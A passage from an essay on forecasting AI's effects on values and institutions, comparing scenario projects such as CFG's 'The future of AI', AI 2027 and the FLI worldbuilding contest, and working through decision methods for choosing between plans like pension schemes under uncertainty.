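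The reasons Caviola and Saad collected would be good material for scenarios about digital minds. In one, millions of people grow attached to AI companions that say they have feelings, and voters demand a law against mistreating any system that makes this claim. Companies then have a reason to train their systems to deny having feelings. As people hear fewer systems claim to have feelings, fewer people believe in digital minds, and support for the law fades. In another, customers prefer companions that seem conscious, so companies compete to build more of them and belief in digital minds keeps spreading.

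In both versions, public belief leads to a law or product that then changes public belief. A single figure, such as 60% after ten years, doesn't show this feedback, though a participant may have considered it before answering. The scenarios, however, give no probability for either version.

### Whether forecasters project their own values

People who forecast moral change may simply expect future generations to agree with them, as Bellamy did in *Looking Backward*. In the AIMS data, people who saw more mind in today's AI systems were more likely to predict that society will care about AI welfare. They gave higher ratings to all six statements about the future, and so did liberals.

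This doesn't prove projection. People who see more mind in AI also expected more cruelty and exploitation, so they weren't just predicting what they hoped for. Similarly, many of Caviola and Saad's participants think digital minds matter a great deal, but they expect the public to underestimate these minds' welfare and mostly oppose giving them civil rights.

But forecasters can project their values without being optimistic. Someone who is sure that digital minds matter may count more of what happens as "cruelty" and assume that anyone who disagrees is biased or badly informed. A sceptic might describe the same future as one in which people sensibly declined to give rights to machines.

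Organisers could check for this by recruiting forecasters with opposite moral views. If supporters of AI rights expect 50% of citizens to agree with them, and opponents expect 15%, at least one group's average must be badly wrong. The organisers could then ask both groups to predict next year's AIMS results and see which came closer. Caviola and Saad likewise recommend adding short-term questions, such as whether digital minds' rights will become politically salient within two years.

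Such tests would catch errors that only one side makes, but not assumptions that supporters and opponents share. One shared assumption is that people in 2050 will still be arguing about protection from harm and civil rights, ideas people developed for humans and animals.

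## Scenarios, and how decisions can use them

Forecasters may not notice an assumption they share until someone describes a future where it is false. Techno-moral scenarios can expose such assumptions about values. Other projects describe whole societies in which AI matches or overtakes people, and their organisers decide what to include in very different ways.

### Nine switches and ten endings

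The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, began by listing 25 developments that could change an important decision about AI, such as a global recession or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

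Nine switches can be set in 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, ways. CFG discarded combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest by similarity, and revised its drafts with the help of 20 experts. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

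In the "Plateau" scenario, for example, progress is gradual, and a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints investors, and people get used to cheap, modest AI tools. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers use it against shops and local governments.

Ruling out a single combination of two switches removes 128 of the 512 settings, so these choices greatly affect which outcomes remain. CFG left out the case where anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also assumed that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors while the American lead over China was less than a year. Read literally, this rules out a Chinese company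 that is a year ahead of everyone. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided not to, and because of these exclusions, a reader can't estimate how likely something is by counting the endings that contain it.

Only one of the switches, the international agreement, is clearly an institution. Job losses were on the long list, but CFG dropped them because it saw them as largely an effect of what AI can do. No switch covers property, courts or elections, so the writers never have to compare a world where courts still work with one where they don't. The stories contain new institutions, such as an EU cyber police force with emergency powers, but only where a writer thought of one.

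### One story in detail

*AI 2027* started from the present instead. The first draft covered events up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. The darker of the two endings was written first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

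A single story has to specify many more details than a set of scenarios. In AI 2027, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, China brings its AI researchers together under one company, and AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. The median can be later than the most likely year. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the median is 2029.

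The writers give two reasons for including so much detail. Writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and concrete claims let people check later who was right. In an early check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

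Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November 2026, AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the story. They used estimates from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had predicted slower progress, says the story felt far-fetched at first but that many details looked "scarily close" to reality a year later. CFG's "Plateau", in which progress has levelled off by late 2026, has been much less accurate.

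This is a good record of forecasting AI, but not yet of forecasting institutions. The luxurious basic income in *AI 2027* appears in 2029, and nothing that has happened so far tests it. *AI 2027* also says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because AI's effects on its own development start to compound from then on. A review in Inference Magazine recommends reading it both as a forecast and as fiction meant to persuade, though the second reading suits the later chapters better.

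### A hopeful future by rule

In 2022, 144 teams entered the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* for a share of up to $100,000. Each team had to describe the year 2045, at least five years after AGI. Under the rules, AI was transforming the world "sector by sector"; the US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power; there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes; and the future looked bright. The worlds had to be plausible, but the institute told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction.

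The contest dealt with institutions more directly than CFG or *AI 2027*. The Future of Life Institute asked entrants who held decision-making power in each of the three great powers, how equally people shared wealth, and which human rights governments respected better or worse than in 2022. Entrants also had to invent a new social institution. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* describes a Cambridge team's second-prize entry. In that world, countries coordinate through the Cores system, which almost the whole world has adopted.

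Some readers of the announcement objected that the rules contradicted each other, because they expected AGI to upset the balance of power and lead to superintelligence within a couple of years. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the institute, replied that the aim was an "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting" scenario. He described this as varying one thing at a time rather than claiming what was most likely. He also noted that the Metaculus forecast at the time was about a 20% chance that going from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years.

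An experimenter in a laboratory can vary one thing and hold everything else fixed, but nobody can hold the balance of power fixed while AGI arrives. The contest could therefore produce ideas about how to govern a world that had stayed balanced, but no evidence that the world would stay balanced. The institute later added that it wanted entrants to work out how to avoid wars and upsets, which is a reasonable use of the rules as long as readers remember that the rules required a good outcome.

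Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, made a more useful criticism in the comments on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. He expected entrants to reach a good future by making convenient assumptions about things nobody controls, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. The writers would have imagined a milder virus and better masks, and a government that planned from their stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to ruin people but too weak to stop the real virus.

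As a remedy, Kokotajlo proposed keeping such background facts realistic and letting writers choose only what people do, however difficult those actions would be. One finalist later admitted to "playing on easy mode" by making it look effortless to get governments to adopt prediction markets. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, another entrant called the safe arrival of AGI in their own story "extremely contrived". Aguirre agreed that a good outcome is more interesting when people bring it about than when they are lucky. By this standard, a writer describing a universal basic income may have a parliament pass a new tax on AI companies, but shouldn't assume that the companies can't move their profits abroad.

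### Why detail is persuasive

Each event a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, because one more thing has to happen. But readers often find the longer story more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. But both events together can't be more likely than a suspension, since every future with both includes a suspension.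 The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Stories about institutions can work in the same way. "Parliament will have lost control of the budget by 2050" may sound far-fetched, but it sounds more likely when the story adds a banking crash in 2041 that only AI systems can manage, followed by emergency powers that nobody repeals. A reader who had never thought of emergency powers may reasonably raise their estimate that parliament will lose control somehow, but they shouldn't think this particular story more likely than the outcome it leads to.

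Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports how scenario exercises affected experts' forecasts. Specialists worked through detailed stories about the futures of Canada and Japan, such as whether Quebec would secede. Afterwards, many gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who drew on many different ideas. They were usually the better forecasters, but they also found it easier to see how almost anything could happen.

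Suppose a forecaster gives a parliament a 15% chance of losing control of its budget. They then read four stories about how this could happen and give each 10%, or 40% in total. They may have overlooked something before, or the stories may have led them to overestimate the chance. One check is to read four equally detailed stories in which the parliament keeps control. If the forecaster gives each of those 25%, the eight stories add up to 140%, and scaling them down to 100% leaves about a 29% chance of losing control. The scaling makes the numbers consistent but doesn't guarantee that they're accurate.

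Leaving probabilities out of scenarios, as CFG did, doesn't protect readers from this effect, because they will form their own impression of how likely each scenario is.

### Plans that work in many futures

Planners can also use scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, by looking for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for this, now known as robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It goes roughly like this:

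1. Analysts list the possible plans, the uncertain facts and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. They run each plan through a very large number of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain facts.
3. In each future, they calculate every plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They pick a plan with low regret in most futures, and look for what the futures where it fails have in common.
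5. They change the plan to deal with those failures, often by adding a rule for changing course, and run the model again.

In the last step, the analysts ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different plan to be better, rather than how likely each future is. People who disagree about the future may still agree on whether the bad outcomes are likely enough to justify changing the plan.

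Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies fixed in advance did badly in some futures. Under another policy, the government would set a near-term target and relax it if costs rose too high. This policy had low regret in many more futures than the fixed ones did.

The method depends on the model including the futures that matter. If courts enforce property rights in every run, the runs can't show which plans would fail if courts stopped enforcing them. CFG could add a switch for this, but the model would also have to calculate what happens next, and nobody has a tested model of an economy whose courts have stopped working. Analysts can still apply the same reasoning by sketching a few futures and guessing as best they can how each plan would do in them.

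### Two plans and three futures

Suppose a government is deciding how to support people in old age after AGI. Plan A relies on present institutions and pays pensions from taxes on wages. Plan B spends some of that money on arrangements that would still help if wages or courts failed, such as a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and local stores of food and medicine. The payoffs, on whatever scale the government uses to measure success, are:

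| | Institutions continue | Institutions change | Institutions collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Plan B | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that institutions continue, and suppose that change and collapse are equally likely. Each then has a probability of (1 − *p*)/2, and the average payoffs are:

Plan A: 10*p* + (2 − 8)(1 − *p*)/2 = 13*p* − 3

Plan B: 7*p* + (5 + 1)(1 − *p*)/2 = 4*p* + 3

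Plan A is better when 13*p* − 3 is greater than 4*p* + 3, that is, when *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that thinks the chance of continuity is between 30% and 60% should choose plan B and doesn't need a more exact forecast.

A forecast near the threshold doesn't settle which plan to choose, but the wrong plan there is only slightly worse than the right one. The forecaster who was unsure how far to trust history gave a parliament either a 74% or a 58% chance of keeping control of its budget. If these were the chances of continuity, plan A would score higher in the first case (6.6 to 6.0) and plan B in the second (5.3 to 4.5).

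The choice between the plans depends only partly on the assumption that change and collapse are equally likely. The threshold would be 50% if collapse were impossible and 75% if change were impossible. So plan A is better for anyone who puts the probability of continuity above 75%, and plan B is better for anyone who puts it below 50%, however they divide the remaining probability between change and collapse.

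The payoffs can matter more. If plan A's payoff in a collapse were −80 instead of −8, continuity would have to be more than 93% likely to justify choosing it. Whoever estimates the worst payoff in the table can therefore almost decide the result. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with arguments for preparing early for AGI, which, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions. They point out that excessive precaution also does harm, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and that this harm is easy to underrate because it is spread out and comes later.

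Someone who refused to use probabilities could compare the plans by their largest regret, which is 9 for plan A (in a collapse) and 3 for plan B (if institutions continue). They would then choose plan B even if continuity were 95% likely, although plan A would do better on average, by 9.35 to 6.8. Even a rough forecast is useful if it can show that this much caution is unnecessary.

### When to think again

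The government might be able to start with plan B and switch to plan A once it was clear that institutions were going to continue. If switching lowered the payoff by 1, the payoffs would be 9, 5 and 1. This approach is better than plan A unless continuity is more than 86% likely, and it is never worse than plan B. But the signal that institutions will continue has to be reliable. If there were a one-in-five chance of a false "all clear" before a collapse, the average payoff in that future would fall from 1 to −1.

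Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure a set of scenarios rather than to find the best plan for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Similarly, governments could prepare for AI futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and have received little attention. Some preparations, such as having officials who can evaluate AI systems, are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives. Others make sense only on a particular schedule. For example, a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that governments will have time to observe AI's effects before they need to act.

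The three descriptions of AI progress given to economists could serve as rough scenarios for this purpose, but the planners would also need to know when to move from one to another. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for reassessment. If AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, plans that assume a long wait for AGI need revising.

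They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a particular policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. The advice is sensible, but a trigger that leads only to a meeting can easily result in no action. A government could avoid both problems by naming who must carry out a review and by when, while leaving its conclusion open.

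A trigger needs resolution criteria as much as a forecasting question does. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic doesn't determine what share of that research AI has automated, so officials who didn't want to revise their plans could accept the estimate and still deny that AI had automated half of the research.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that different policies need different triggers. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before their release, while policies on jobs can respond to changes in wages and employment. But passing laws and setting up programmes for retraining or better unemployment insurance takes years, so governments should build these before the job losses start. If AGI arrives within the next few years, as some heads of AI companies expect, many preparations won't be ready in time.

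Their examples hardly cover the institutions themselves, but one could choose triggers for those too. A finance ministry could watch what share of tax revenue comes from wages, since a fall would weaken one of governments' reasons for keeping citizens content. A parliament could record how often it changes AI-drafted budgets. If it made no changes for several years, it would be worth checking whether members still could, while they might still be able to fix the problem.

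### Whether to act on long-range predictions

*Dos Capital* quotes Séb Krier's warning about fragile chains of assumptions. Krier also doubts that long-range predictions are much use for making decisions. He finds them interesting and useful for widening the range of options, but "rarely" informative enough to act on decisively now. He thinks we are "basically hill-climbing" (taking whichever next step is an improvement, then reassessing) on a landscape we can't fully see.

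This approach works well when the steps are small and reversible. A city that tries an AI system in its housing office can stop using it next year. It works less well when preparation takes many years, as it would for a large public investment fund, or when a step is hard to reverse. If a country lets AI systems own property and they soon hold most of its wealth, voters may no longer be able to repeal the law.

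A prediction can also affect a decision without being sufficient on its own. The government in the example already knows what the plans cost, so it needs to know only whether the probability is above or below two-thirds. Carrying on as before (plan A) also relies on a prediction, because it is a good choice only if institutions are likely to continue. Krier's doubt applies more strongly to advice that depends on many details, such as which shares to buy today.

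### Effects too distant to weigh

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a deeper difficulty in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost everything we do has effects that continue long after we can trace them. Helping someone across the road may delay a driver by a few seconds, which may affect whom the driver meets, which children are born and, centuries later, whether a war starts. Greaves thinks these possibilities needn't trouble us much. You have no more reason to expect a war from helping than from walking past, so they cancel out when you decide what to do.

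A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would give citizens an income that didn't depend on wages. But it would also make the government's finances depend on those companies' profits, so ministers might hesitate to regulate them. Either effect could shape politics for generations, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where there are real reasons on both sides and the possible effects don't cancel out.

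This is a problem for the example of the two plans, because its payoffs covered only effects the government could estimate. Suppose the distant effects might favour either plan by up to 100 points, and the evidence doesn't support any particular figure in between. Then a difference of three or even nine points in the table can't show which plan is better overall.

One reply is that keeping plan A doesn't avoid the problem, since plan A has distant effects too. Cluelessness gives no reason to prefer the familiar plan, so the government may as well decide by the effects it can foresee. Greaves could answer that it is arbitrary to ignore the effects that matter most. That answer is strong against someone who claims to do what is best for all of history, but weaker against a pensions minister, whose job is to look after people who will retire within the next forty years.

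Another reply is to prefer plans that people can change later, when they will know more. A fund that parliament can sell is easier to correct than a constitutional right to its dividends. But the power to sell the fund also lets a corrupt government loot it. The case for reversible plans is strongest when the alternative is lock-in.
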